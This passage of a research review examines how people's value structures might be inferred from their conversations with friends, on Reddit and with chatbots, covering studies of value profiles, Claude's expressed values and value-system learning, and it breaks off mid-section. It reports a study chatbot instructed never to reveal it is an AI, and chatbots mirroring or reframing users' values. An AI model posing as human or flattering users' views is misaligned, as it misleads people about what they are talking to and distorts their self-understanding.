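If Ruth's profiles differ, she may have one value structure that she expresses unevenly, or she may have several. The first view fits Schwartz's theory better, since it holds that values persist across situations but each situation brings only some of them to mind. Ruth would talk to her manager about achievement and to her brother about their father because those subjects come up, but her priorities would stay the same.

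If the self depends on the scene, as Goffman's account suggests, there may be no single ranking of values behind a person's fronts. Ruth could put career first with her manager and family first with her brother, and be sincere both times.

Koo and colleagues don't treat any relationship's profile as more authentic than another, or as a noisy estimate of the general profile that the PVQ measures. By contrast, *Uncovering Value Dynamics in Conversations Using Computational Methods* (Chopra, 2025), a master's thesis that analysed talk at a leadership conference, describes a "Value Expression Gap" between people's stated priorities and the values they express in conversation. The word "gap" implies that the two ought to match. On Koo and colleagues' view, a person who ranks achievement highly but rarely shows it to her friends has no mismatch to correct.

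Some of their participants described themselves as if they had a single structure of values. One said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. Another thought her constant values described her, while the ones that varied showed how she treated different people. But they had all just filled in the PVQ, which asks for a single set of priorities and may have encouraged them to think that way.

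Both views predict that profiles will differ, so more profiles won't show which view is right. One participant led one group project and was an ordinary member of another, with similar people in both. He showed more power and less benevolence when he led. Leading a project involves telling others what to do, so few people would conclude that he has a separate value structure for each project.

A better test would hold the choice constant. Suppose Ruth's brother and her manager each ask whether she would take the job if her father had good professional care. If she gives both the same answer, her profiles probably differ because the two relationships raise different subjects. If her answers differ, she may be telling each of them what they want to hear, so we would also need to know what she does. It is hard to describe someone with a single ranking if they consistently resolve the same conflict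 differently in different relationships, in what they do as well as what they say.

A defender of the single structure could still reply that the ranking depends on the situation, with family first at home and career first at work. The dispute is then largely about how to count structures. For predicting Ruth's choices, the useful question is how much it helps to know which relationship she is in, beyond knowing her general priorities. Researchers could measure this by comparing how well they predict people's decisions from the PVQ alone and from the PVQ plus a profile for the relationship.

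### Value profiles from Reddit

Private chats are hard to collect, so most studies of values in conversation use public ones. Reddit, which hosts thousands of discussion forums, is a common source because researchers can follow one person across many threads.

In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) separated the values people usually emphasise from those they emphasise to a particular listener. They studied ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. For each of 704 commenters, they calculated a baseline by averaging the values the person expressed in all their other threads. They treat this baseline as a record of what the person tends to express elsewhere, not as the person's intrinsic values.

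Commenters were slightly more likely to earn a delta when their baseline values were close to those in the original post. Each extra standard deviation of distance lowered the odds by about 8%. In a separate sample, each extra standard deviation of distance between the two people's values over the whole exchange lowered the odds by about 32%. Their distance in the opening exchange made no clear difference.

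Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh interpret this as commenters gradually appealing to what the poster cares about. But their final profiles cover what both people wrote, so the poster may have moved toward the commenter instead. Someone who has just been convinced often explains why in the other person's terms. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh also did not find that successful commenters departed significantly further from their baselines than unsuccessful ones.

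The baselines contain little data, which limits what they can show about individuals. Commenters expressed or opposed an average of about two of the nineteen values per thread, and half of the commenters had seven threads or fewer. A typical baseline therefore has around 14 readings across the nineteen values.

Longer records haven't solved the problem. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (van der Meer, Vossen and colleagues, 2023) built profiles of about 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. If the profiles capture what people care about, users who disagree should tend to have less similar profiles than users who agree. The study tested this 100 times, using five forums, four measures of similarity and five minimum amounts of data. Only six tests supported the prediction, five of them in the forum about Black Lives Matter, and most of the 100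 favoured no difference. Epstein and colleagues overstate the result when they summarise the study as linking different values to disagreement.

The result doesn't prove the profiles wrong, because two people can hold the same values and disagree about the facts. But van der Meer and colleagues counted how often a user's comments touched on a value without recording whether the user supported or opposed it, so someone who attacks religious custom every day would score high on tradition. When they replaced one profile in each pair with PVQ answers from 26 people, most of the tests became inconclusive.

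Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, added a second model to judge whether a post supports or opposes the value it mentions. The atheism forum, for example, is among those that discuss tradition most, but its stance toward tradition is negative. The researchers profiled 11,616 forums and made no claims about individuals.

Across 32 countries, the values on national forums had an average correlation of −0.03 with survey results, which is almost no relationship. Correlations were stronger for American states, where how much a state's forum discussed tradition had a correlation of 0.55 with how conservative the state was and 0.63 with how religious it was. However, this measures how much people discuss tradition, not how much they favour it.

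The country result is a reason not to treat online talk as a substitute for a survey. Reddit users aren't typical of their countries, and the researchers had to translate many of the posts. They also discarded posts with fewer than ten upvotes to reduce noise, so the profiles partly describe what each audience likes to read.

### Judgments of everyday conduct

On the forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were part of and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Scruples* (2020) collected 32,766 of these stories with 626,714 verdicts from readers, and used the verdicts to estimate what share of the community holds each opinion. The average story has 19 verdicts, but the median is only eight, because a few popular stories attract most of the verdicts. If eight readers split six to two, the share of the community that agrees with the six could plausibly be anywhere from about 40%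 to over 90%.

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, took 104,000 one-sentence situations, about 60% from the titles of Reddit posts and the rest from an advice column and a collection of short stories. They ignored the votes on the Reddit posts and paid online workers to write 292,000 "rules of thumb" about the situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". The workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule and how much social pressure there is to follow it. The judgments are therefore the workers' own, and Forbes and colleagues limit their scope to English-speaking North America.

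Conflicting rules can apply to the same situation. If someone punches a friend who stole from them, for example, the rules include that it is unacceptable to injure people, that people shouldn't steal, that it is bad to betray a friend, and that it is OK to want revenge.

These are norms rather than values, but they could help an observer learn someone's values. Ruth's remark that "you don't leave your father with strangers" is a rule of thumb. If nearly everyone around her accepts it, it reveals little about her. We learn more about someone who endorses a rule that people disagree on. Collections of judgments could therefore help estimate how often people in general say such things, which a choice model for speech needs.

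Most rules in *Social Chemistry 101* have too few ratings for this, but 50 people rated each of 400 rules, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reuses those ratings. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) uses the rules to explain the verdicts of 30 especially active individual commenters on r/AmITheAsshole. The researchers first had to write opposing versions of many rules, because the originals usually supported only one side.

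### Public argument and private chat

Public argument is easier to label than private chat because people explain their reasons to strangers. Borenstein and colleagues found that ChangeMyView was among the forums with the most value-laden talk. They also observe that a randomly chosen Reddit post is unlikely to express any of Schwartz's values. In Value Faces, however, the model labelled nearly every conversation as containing evidence about conformity. A whole conversation contains more text than a single post, but the difference in results is so large that the two labelling methods probably also use different standards of evidence.

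In public, people choose which arguments to have, and they may be trying to win votes or a delta. Someone who argues about free speech every night may care about it deeply or just enjoy arguing. In private, people respond to what friends and relatives bring up, and what they say has consequences. For example, if Ruth tells her brother she will take over the Sunday visits, he will expect her to turn up.

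But people are sometimes more candid in public than in private. Ruth may be unable to tell anyone who knows her father that she doesn't want to spend her forties caring for him, but could easily post it on an anonymous confessions forum. A researcher who read only her private chats would miss this, and one who read only the post might think she doesn't love him.

The studies also differ in how well researchers can check their conclusions. Koo and colleagues could ask each participant what a message meant, whereas researchers working from old Reddit threads usually can't. van der Meer and colleagues call for datasets that pair people's posts with their self-reported values. Adding private chats from the same people would show directly how closely the values they argue for in public match the ones they express to people they know.

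## What do people's conversations with AI systems show?

The 20 people who texted a chatbot for Yun and colleagues also filled in the PVQ, so the researchers could compare the participants' answers with the values a model inferred from the chats.

### A month of talking to Day

The researchers named the chatbot Day. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to behave like a good friend, have opinions, admit when it was bored and never identify itself as an AI. Participants had to chat with Day at least eight times, for at least five minutes each time. On average, they sent 159 messages over 24 days, though one finished in about a week and another took more than seven weeks.

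Yun and colleagues wanted values to come up naturally, so Day's basic instructions didn't mention them. But at the start of a session, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the participant's earlier chats and wrote Day a strategy for the next chat. One version of Gemini's instructions told it to consider the person's core motivations, fears and values. So the conversations were more directed than ordinary chat, and probably more revealing.

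Gemini then answered the PVQ on each participant's behalf. For each of the 57 portraits, it used the chat history to produce a reply in the person's voice, a rating from 1 to 6, a confidence level and supporting evidence.

### How close the ratings came

The model's rating exactly matched the participant's 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would give an exact match 17% of the time. The within-one-point figure is harder to judge, because most people consider most values at least mildly important, and a program that answered 5 to every portrait would be within one point of every answer of 4, 5 or 6.

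Kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, is more informative. Yun and colleagues used a version that gives partial credit for near misses. These are some of their results:

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Benevolence–caring | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
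| Power–resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security–societal | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction–thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

(The percentages imply 63 pairs of answers per value, which is three portraits for 21 people, although the study reports 20.)

Kappa averages 0.25 over all nineteen values. For self-direction–thought, the model came within a point three quarters of the time, but kappa is about zero. This is probably because nearly everyone says it's important to form their own opinions. A model that assumes this will be roughly right about each person, even if it can't tell them apart.

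The study's overall correlation between inferred and self-reported values, about 0.58, may be inflated in the same way. If most participants put caring above dominance and the model predicts that everyone does, the correlation rises even if the model has learned nothing about individuals. A harder test would be to check whether the profile inferred from Ruth's chats is closer to her own survey answers than to other people's.

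The model's three ratings for each value were about as consistent with one another as the participants' were. The median consistency was 0.78 for the model and 0.72 for the participants, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But consistent ratings can still be wrong, as they were for face, where the model and the participants were equally consistent (0.78) but the model could barely tell who cared about their public image.

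Participants also compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own survey answers and one on the model's. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from their own answers represented them better. The other five included a woman who had misread some of the questions and another who thought that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale. A man in this group thought the model had done best on the questions he had found most ambiguous. Some of the disagreement between the model and the survey therefore probably comes from problems with the survey.

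### Silence and other errors

The model had to give every portrait a number. Its instructions, as Yun and colleagues print them, have no equivalent of the "no data" option that Koo and colleagues gave their model. One man had never discussed his country's security with Day. He had given himself a 5 for wanting his country to be secure and stable, but the model gave him a 2 on the grounds that he didn't really think about it.

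The model didn't always give a low score to values that participants hadn't mentioned. Another participant hadn't raised national security either, but the model inferred a 5 from his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. This matched his own rating, and the reasoning impressed him. In another case, the model drew the wrong conclusion from a similarly distant topic. It cited a cheap but good kebab as evidence that a participant didn't care about being wealthy, although he had rated wealth at 5.

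Across the study, the model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that it inherited a bias towards openness to change from its training data. This is plausible, since the models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested on Russian texts also overcounted openness to change and undercounted conservation.

But gaps in the conversations could have had the same effect. Participants were in their twenties, and a casual chat gives people that age many chances to mention their own plans and few to mention customs. A model extracted 2,207 topics from the chats, of which 23.4% were about people and 6.3% were about culture. Rerunning the ratings with a "no data" option would help separate the two explanations, because errors caused by missing information should mostly disappear, while a bias from training should still appear in the remaining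 ratings.

The model also confused one motive with another. One woman had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist, so the model gave her a 6 for wanting no one to ever shame her. She had given herself a 3, and explained that she doesn't really care what other people think. Another participant said the model had mistaken shame he inflicted on himself for concern about his image.

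One man enjoyed "psychoanalysing" Day and provoking interesting reactions. The model gave him a 5 for wanting the power to make people do what he wants, while he gave himself a 2. He said he was just curious. People may tease and test a chatbot in ways they wouldn't with a friend, especially if the chatbot insists it is human, so this behaviour is weak evidence about how they want to treat people.

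### Answers written in someone's voice

Yun and colleagues also had a model answer five questions as if it were each participant. Two of the questions, including one about what responsibility the wealthy have to society, were the same for everyone. Each participant had written the other three as questions they would ask a potential friend. The model wrote four answers to each question, each based on different information, and participants rated how much each answer was "like me" without knowing what information it was based on.

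| Basis of the answer | Average rating (0% = not like me at all, 100% = very much like me) |
|---|---|
| The person's chat history | 77% |
| The person's survey scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| Views opposite to the person's | 35% |

The 77% is an average rating of about 4.85 out of 6, not the share of participants who recognised themselves. The lead over the survey-based answers was only 0.2 points, and individual ratings typically varied by more than a full point. On the question about wealth, the survey-based answers did slightly better.

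The chat-based answers also had an advantage that has little to do with values, because the model had seen how each person writes and what they do. One woman said an answer felt personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights. Yun and colleagues used a single rating for opinions and style because people in their trials judged both at once. They acknowledge that an answer could score well for its tone while misrepresenting the person's views. Rewriting all four answers in the same plain style would show how much of the lead came from style.

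The survey-based answers did surprisingly well, given that the model was given only nineteen numbers. A questionnaire may predict someone's opinion on a general question nearly as well as three hours of chat.

### Explanations that change people's minds

Participants could read the model's reasons for each rating, and some changed their minds. The man who had rated national security at 5 read the model's explanation that he didn't really think about it, and he agreed. He may have realised that he had overstated his concern, or he may have been swayed by a fluent explanation to discount something he does value. Yun and colleagues call the second possibility automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

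Other changes look more like corrections. One man concluded that he had misunderstood several survey questions. A woman who had rated care for nature a 5 thought the model's rating of 2 was fair, because she cares about nature but does little to protect it. But she had answered a question about what matters to her, and the model's reasoning led her to consider what she does instead.

After the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues treat this as a finding about how people perceive the system and warn against taking it as proof of accuracy. Researchers could easily test whether agreement reflects accuracy by giving some participants an explanation of the model's actual rating and others an equally fluent explanation of a rating three points away. If both groups were persuaded equally often, participants' agreement after reading an explanation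 would not be evidence that the rating was accurate.

### Values in everyday use of Claude

Day was built to be a friend, while most people use chatbots to get something done. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 (44%) in which Claude's answer required interpretation and not just facts. A language model then described, in its own words, the values that the user and Claude each expressed.

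Huang and colleagues counted any value that Claude's choices implied, but to protect users' privacy, they counted users' values only when users stated them. For example, someone planning a reunion might say they want everyone to come and the event to strengthen family bonds, which would count as valuing "family bonds". But if they also asked whether to book a nice resort or a modest campground, that wouldn't count as evidence that they cared about including poorer relatives. Ruth's "I'd like to decide this one for myself" would count, but her question about moving costs wouldn't.

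| Users' most common values | Share of conversations | Claude's most common values | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% | Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Efficiency | 2.6% | Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Clarity | 2.2% | Transparency | 17.4% |
| Professionalism | 1.5% | Clarity | 16.6% |
| Directness | 1.5% | Thoroughness | 14.3% |

The model found no user values in 54.9% of the conversations and no Claude values in 1.4%. The rules for users and Claude differed, so this gap doesn't show that Claude brings more values to a conversation than its users do.

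Most of the top ten user values, including accuracy, simplicity and precision, look like requirements for a piece of work. Someone who asks for a direct cover letter may be tactful everywhere else, so the request is weak evidence of what they value across situations. Human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time, which supports the labelling but doesn't show that people hold those values outside the request. The 2,483 distinct user values are best read as a list of things people ask for, some of which reflect deeper priorities.

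### When the chatbot repeats a user's values

Huang and colleagues also classified how Claude responded to users' values. It mostly supported them, and it often mirrored positive ones such as authenticity. When people asked about relationships or their own wellbeing, it typically reframed their values, acknowledging their concerns but suggesting another way of seeing them. It strongly resisted users' values in 3.0% of the conversations, usually when a request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

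Mirroring can make a log look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose someone who puts independence first is three times as likely as anyone else to make Ruth's remark about deciding for herself (the numbers are invented). An observer who starts out 50% sure that Ruth puts independence first should move to 75% after the remark. The chatbot then praises her independence and later returns to the theme, and she agrees both times. If the observer counts each "yes" as evidence as strong as the original remark, they will reach 96%. But almost anyone would agree with a friendly restatement of their own words, so the observer should stay close to 75%.

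Reframing can cause a worse error because the new idea comes from the chatbot. Day told one participant that they had become so good at reading what everyone else wanted that they had "lost touch with" their own preferences. This interprets the person's life in terms of self-direction, the value that Gemini tended to overestimate. If people went along with such suggestions, Gemini may have attributed values to them that Day had introduced. Researchers could check for this by having a model rate each person again using only what that person wrote before Day offered an interpretation. Removing Day's messages wouldn't be enough, since the participants' replies to them would remain.

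Users may seldom object when a chatbot gets them wrong. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by a panel of volunteers in the United States. Only 19% of the political conversations contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answers. In the rest, an observer can't tell whether the user agreed, disagreed or didn't care. In 80% of disputes, the user asserted a view they already held. Disputes are thus rare but unusually good evidence of the user's own views, because the user is contradicting the chatbot instead of following it.

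Comparing what Ruth tells different friends can show how each friend influences what she says. But if a chatbot supports nearly everyone, a researcher could compare thousands of its users without learning what any of them would say to a listener who disagreed.

### How often people discuss what matters to them

Users write their opening request before the chatbot replies, so mirroring can't affect it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used only opening requests in their count of value tensions, though their reason was that tensions that emerge over several turns are harder to detect. They used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the requests for personal advice from 10,000 English requests in WildChat and to identify which of the nineteen values were central to each. A request counted as a tension if at least two of its central values, such as achievement and benevolence, came from different higher-order groups.

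Only 92 of the 10,000 requests sought personal advice, and 23 of those contained a tension. The 25% figure therefore comes from a small sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 35%. Those 23 requests were 0.23% of the total.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe their estimate as conservative, and Ruth's case shows why. The count would have missed her conversation because her opening request was only about salaries and moving costs. It would also miss a conflict within one group, such as between what she owes her father and what she owes her brother.

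Still, the low rate limits what we can learn about any one person from logs. The Rutgers figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, or about 52 conversations per person in a year. At the WildChat rate, these conversations would include one opening request with a value tension for every eight people. This is a rough estimate because the two groups of users differ. Even if tensions were ten times as common, a typical person would produce about one a year, far too few to cover the 171 pairs of values.

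Other counts also suggest that few chatbot conversations are about personal matters. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. According to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, 1.9% were about relationships, feelings and personal reflections, compared with 28.3% for practical guidance. In the Rutgers data, 22% of conversations touched on health, and a fifth of those, or about 4% of all conversations, were about emotional support. The studies define personal talk differently, which probably explains part of the gap.

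By contrast, people were the most common subject in the chats with Day, which asked about participants' lives and remembered the answers. Logs from companion chatbots may therefore cover personal values much better than logs from general assistants. But a companion also has more opportunity to influence what people say about themselves.

### Who talks about what

Much of what people discuss with a chatbot reflects their circumstances. In the Rutgers panel, health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, more than any other subject. Its share peaked at about one in eight conversations around 5 and 6 a.m., while work peaked at about one in nine mid-morning. Questions about schoolwork rose in late August and fell by half over the winter break. A profile built from a student's term-time messages could easily overstate how much they care about achievement.

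Mothers in the panel asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers did. Mothers may do more of the caring, or fathers may ask their partner instead of a chatbot, so the difference doesn't show that mothers value their children's health more. How often someone raises a subject depends partly on their responsibilities and on whom else they can ask. Similarly, if Ruth's brother never asks a chatbot about Parkinson's disease, he may be indifferent to their father's illness, or he may rely on Ruth to know about it.

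The panel's political conversations provide limited evidence about values. Of all the panel's conversations, 7.8% involved politics, government or law, and 53% of these were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, compared with 43% about society at large. Just over half the panel had no political conversation all year, and about half had none in which health was even a secondary subject. A full year of these people's logs would give an observer little direct evidence about values such as societal security.

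The people in the logs also differ from everyone else. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. The earliest users were disproportionately male, though the gap had narrowed dramatically by then. The Rutgers panel covers only people willing to share their conversations with researchers. They may differ from other users in how much they value privacy, which would be a serious problem for a study of values.

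*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's study, recruited active users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and collected their complete ChatGPT histories. It excludes people who mainly use Gemini or the assistants built into WhatsApp and search engines. Even a complete history from one chatbot can leave out much of what a person tells other chatbots. If Ruth uses one at the hospital and another on her phone at night, researchers with access only to the first might see a year of questions about drug interactions and staff rotas but miss her conversations about her father.

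## How can the relations between values be recovered?

If a researcher had ten years of Ruth's conversations, with the right values labelled in every one, they would still have only a list of her values. To describe her value structure, they would also have to work out how those values relate to one another, which can mean four things.

| Relation | In Ruth's case | What an observer needs |
|---|---|---|
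| Two values appear together | Family and career tend to come up in the same conversations | A record of which values appear in each conversation |
| One value outranks another | She turns down the job to stay near her father | Cases where the two conflict, the side she took, and the circumstances |
| One value serves another | She wants a higher salary so that she can pay for his care | Her reasons, or what she would want if those reasons disappeared |
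| One value replaces another | She used to think a good daughter visits every day, and now thinks a good daughter makes sure he is well looked after | What guided her before and after, and whether she thinks she understands the matter better now |

The same two values can be related in several of these ways. Family and career might appear together because they conflict, because Ruth's career supports her family, or because her friends always ask about both. Counting how often they appear together is the easiest measurement, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

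### Values that appear together

Say Ruth's record contains 1,000 conversations, and family comes up in 100 of them and career in 200. If the two were unrelated, they would come up together in about 20. If they come up together in 40, they are related. A chi-squared test measures how far such counts depart from what chance would produce, and Anthropic used one to find which of Claude's values go with which of its users' values.

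Testing every pair becomes unwieldy when the list of values is long, since 339 values make 57,291 pairs. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, instead looks for a few dimensions that summarise how the values relate. The researchers started with the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's responses and grouped them by hand into 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, drawing equally on three Claude models and 20 languages. A Claude model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's side of each conversation. The researchers then applied a statistical procedure to these labels to look for groups of values that Claude tends to express together.

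It produced four axes. The first runs from deference (accommodating what the user wants) to caution about possible harm. The second runs from warmth to rigor, and the third from depth to brevity. The fourth runs from candor (which includes admitting uncertainty) to execution (producing a polished and confident answer).

Some values appear together only because of a conversation's subject. Claude will express both warmth and respect when helping with a eulogy, for example, whatever its general leanings. The researchers therefore controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. The four axes account for about 15% of the variation left after those controls. If the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, four axes would capture about 1.2%, so the pattern is real, but it leaves most of the differences between conversations unexplained.

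The axes are better at describing averages than single conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned most strongly of the three models, 0.24 standard deviations towards caution. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, about 59% of Claude Opus 4.7's conversations are more cautious than the overall average, compared with 50% for a model with no lean.

The two ends of an axis aren't always opposites. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study, notes that more warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution. But depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution, so those two of the four axes aren't strict trade-offs.

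Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, labeled the conversations. If Sonnet treats "warm" and "encouraging" as near-synonyms, it may mark both whenever either applies. The axis would then partly describe how Sonnet groups words. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but didn't rule out some remaining bias between languages. A translation test can't detect a bias that Sonnet has in every language. Repeating the analysis with labels from another company's model would be more informative.

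### Would the method work for users?

All four axes describe the values Claude expresses. The researchers labelled users' values by the same process, but used those labels only as a control. They could presumably compute axes for users from the same data, but these would be harder to interpret.

Any given user value appears in few conversations. Even the most common one Huang and colleagues counted appeared in under 4% of them. Suppose two unrelated values each appear in 2% of conversations. They would appear together about 124 times in a sample as large as Anthropic's, which is enough to analyse. But someone who has 52 conversations a year, the average in the Rutgers panel, would mention both in the same conversation about once every 48 years.

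Researchers would therefore have to pool many people, and a pattern across people can differ from the pattern within any one of them. Students may talk mostly about careers and retired people mostly about family, so the two values seldom occur together across all users, even though they constantly do for Ruth. Claude's axes largely avoid this problem because the data contain only three speakers, each with about 100,000 conversations.

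The controls would also need rethinking. Removing the effect of topic makes sense for Claude, which doesn't choose what to talk about. But Ruth chooses at least some of the time, and her choices are part of the evidence about what matters to her. We would lose that evidence if we controlled for topic, but without the control we would confuse her values with her circumstances.

Even with a perfect set of user axes, co-occurrence alone would not show how two values are related. When Claude is both warm and encouraging, the two values appear together because they are compatible. But people often mention two values together because they are torn between them, a pattern Poole and Jahanbakhsh relied on to count value tensions.

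### Which value wins

To learn which value takes priority, a researcher has to read the 40 conversations in which Ruth's family and career both come up. Suppose the two conflict in all 40, and Ruth sides with family in 30 of them. The odds that she sides with family are then 30 to 10, or 3, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, which is 1.10. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β set to 1, the log-odds equal the difference in how much the two options are worth to her. If she had sided with career 30 times instead, the two values would still have come up together in 40 conversations, but the log-odds would have been −1.10.

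Now suppose a relative was ill at the time of 20 of these conversations.

| Conversations | Sides with family | Sides with career | Share for family | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 1.10 |
| A relative is ill | 18 | 2 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Nobody is ill | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0.41 |

A system given only the first row would predict "family" with 75% confidence every time. That confidence would be too low when someone is ill and too high when everyone is well.

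Forty conversations is a small sample for conclusions like these. If illness made no difference to Ruth, chance would produce a gap this large between the two groups about 6% of the time. The last row is even weaker evidence. Tossing a coin 20 times gives a split of 12 to 8 or more lopsided about half the time, so we can't tell from this row whether she has any preference between family and career when nobody is ill.

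Those calculations also assume 40 separate decisions. If Ruth discussed the same job offer in 11 of the 18 conversations, those 11 conversations give the researcher only one decision. Grouping conversations by decision would fix this but leave even less data.

The table can also mislead because it counts every conflict equally. Missing a training day to take her father to the doctor hurts Ruth's career very little, while refusing to run a department hurts it a great deal. Someone who puts career first might still side with family in 30 out of 40 cases if most were like the training day.

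### What a value means and how much it weighs

Research on value-system learning deals with this by separating two things that a simple count combines, which Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) call the grounding and the value system in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*. The grounding specifies what each value means in a particular setting by scoring how well each option serves it. The value system specifies how a person combines those scores.

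Their example is a driver choosing between two routes. The numbers are negative because they represent costs.

| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Total, with efficiency weighted 2 and sustainability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| By motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver might care twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, yet take the slower route because it saves a lot of fuel and adds only a little time. An observer who inferred the driver's priorities from this one choice would wrongly conclude that sustainability matters more to the driver.

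Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that "twice as much" depends on the units. If we measured fuel in units half the size, the fuel numbers would double, and the same driver would have weights of 4 and 1. So a claim that Ruth weighs family three times as heavily as career is meaningless until someone specifies what counts as one unit of each.

The distinction also allows another explanation for Ruth's 40 conversations. Suppose she always weighs family and career equally, and every conflict puts 1 unit of career at stake. If 1.41 units of family are at stake when everyone is well and 3.20 when someone is ill, the gaps are 0.41 and 2.20, as in the table. On this account, her priorities never changed, but her father needed her more. To decide between the two accounts, an observer needs a separate estimate of the stakes, perhaps from what Ruth says about how her father is doing.

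The method first trains a neural network to score options on a single value, using experts' comparisons of pairs of options, such as how much more sustainable one route is than another. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the weights from a person's observed choices.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents whose weights they had set themselves. In a firefighting task with two values, the method recovered the weights almost exactly. An agent with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, came out at 0.601 and 0.401. The second task used a road network based on Shanghai's and added comfort as a third value. There the method reproduced the agents' routes perfectly but sometimes got the weights wrong:

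| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights of one agent | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Weights the method inferred | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

This agent cared nothing about sustainability, but fast roads also tend to save fuel, so its choices looked like those of someone who cared a little. The inferred weights still predicted its preference between random pairs of routes 95% of the time. They would presumably do worse on a new network where driving on the fast roads burned more fuel. Similarly, if every job Ruth has turned down was both far from her father and under a demanding manager, we can't tell from her refusals how much each mattered.

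These conditions were favourable because the researchers gave the method each agent's complete pattern of choices instead of a limited sample, and the agents acted only on their values, except to break ties. The method also assumes that people in a society agree on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect this to hold in some settings, such as medical ethics, but not in every multicultural society. Even coworkers may disagree about whether fairness means a balance of give and take or an equal share of the work. If Ruth thinks caring for her father means being with him and her brother thinks it means paying for a good nurse, a shared definition would make one of them look neglectful.

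Related work extends the idea to groups. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), a person's value system is a set of positive weights that add to 1. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) then describes a society by a shared grounding, several sets of weights, and a rule that assigns each person to one of the sets. Using several sets avoids a misleading average. If half of a town weighs family and career at 0.8 and 0.2, and the other half at 0.2 and 0.8, the average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which don't match anyone's in the town.

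To apply any of this to conversations, researchers would need a grounding for everyday decisions, so that a program could estimate how much moving four hours away would harm Ruth's relationship with her father. Language models could supply rough estimates. Ruth's own description of the stakes would often be better, but it may be biased, since people who have made up their minds tend to describe the stakes in a way that supports their decision.

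### Values that serve other values

Ruth may want a higher salary because she likes being well paid, or because her father will soon need a full-time carer. Her conversations could get the same value labels in both cases. The systems built by Koo and colleagues and by Yun and colleagues score each value separately, so they would record that she cares about money but not why.

The difference shows up when circumstances change. With the state paying for her father's care, Ruth would lose much of her interest in the salary if she had wanted the money for him, but not if she liked being well paid. An observer can therefore look for cases in which the supposed purpose disappeared, or ask her to imagine one. People sometimes state the link directly, as in "I only need the money for Dad". This is one of the few relations that a single sentence can establish, if the speaker is sincere and knows her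 own reasons.

Some researchers don't count purely instrumental wants as values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) adopts the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Its example is choosing a restaurant for reconnecting with an old friend. You want it to be open and you want it to be intimate, but only the second expresses something you care about for its own sake.

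### Values that replace others

The same paper proposes Moral Graph Elicitation, a way to record which values people regard as improvements on others. The paper calls one value "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there, because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it against other concerns.

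The process runs as follows.

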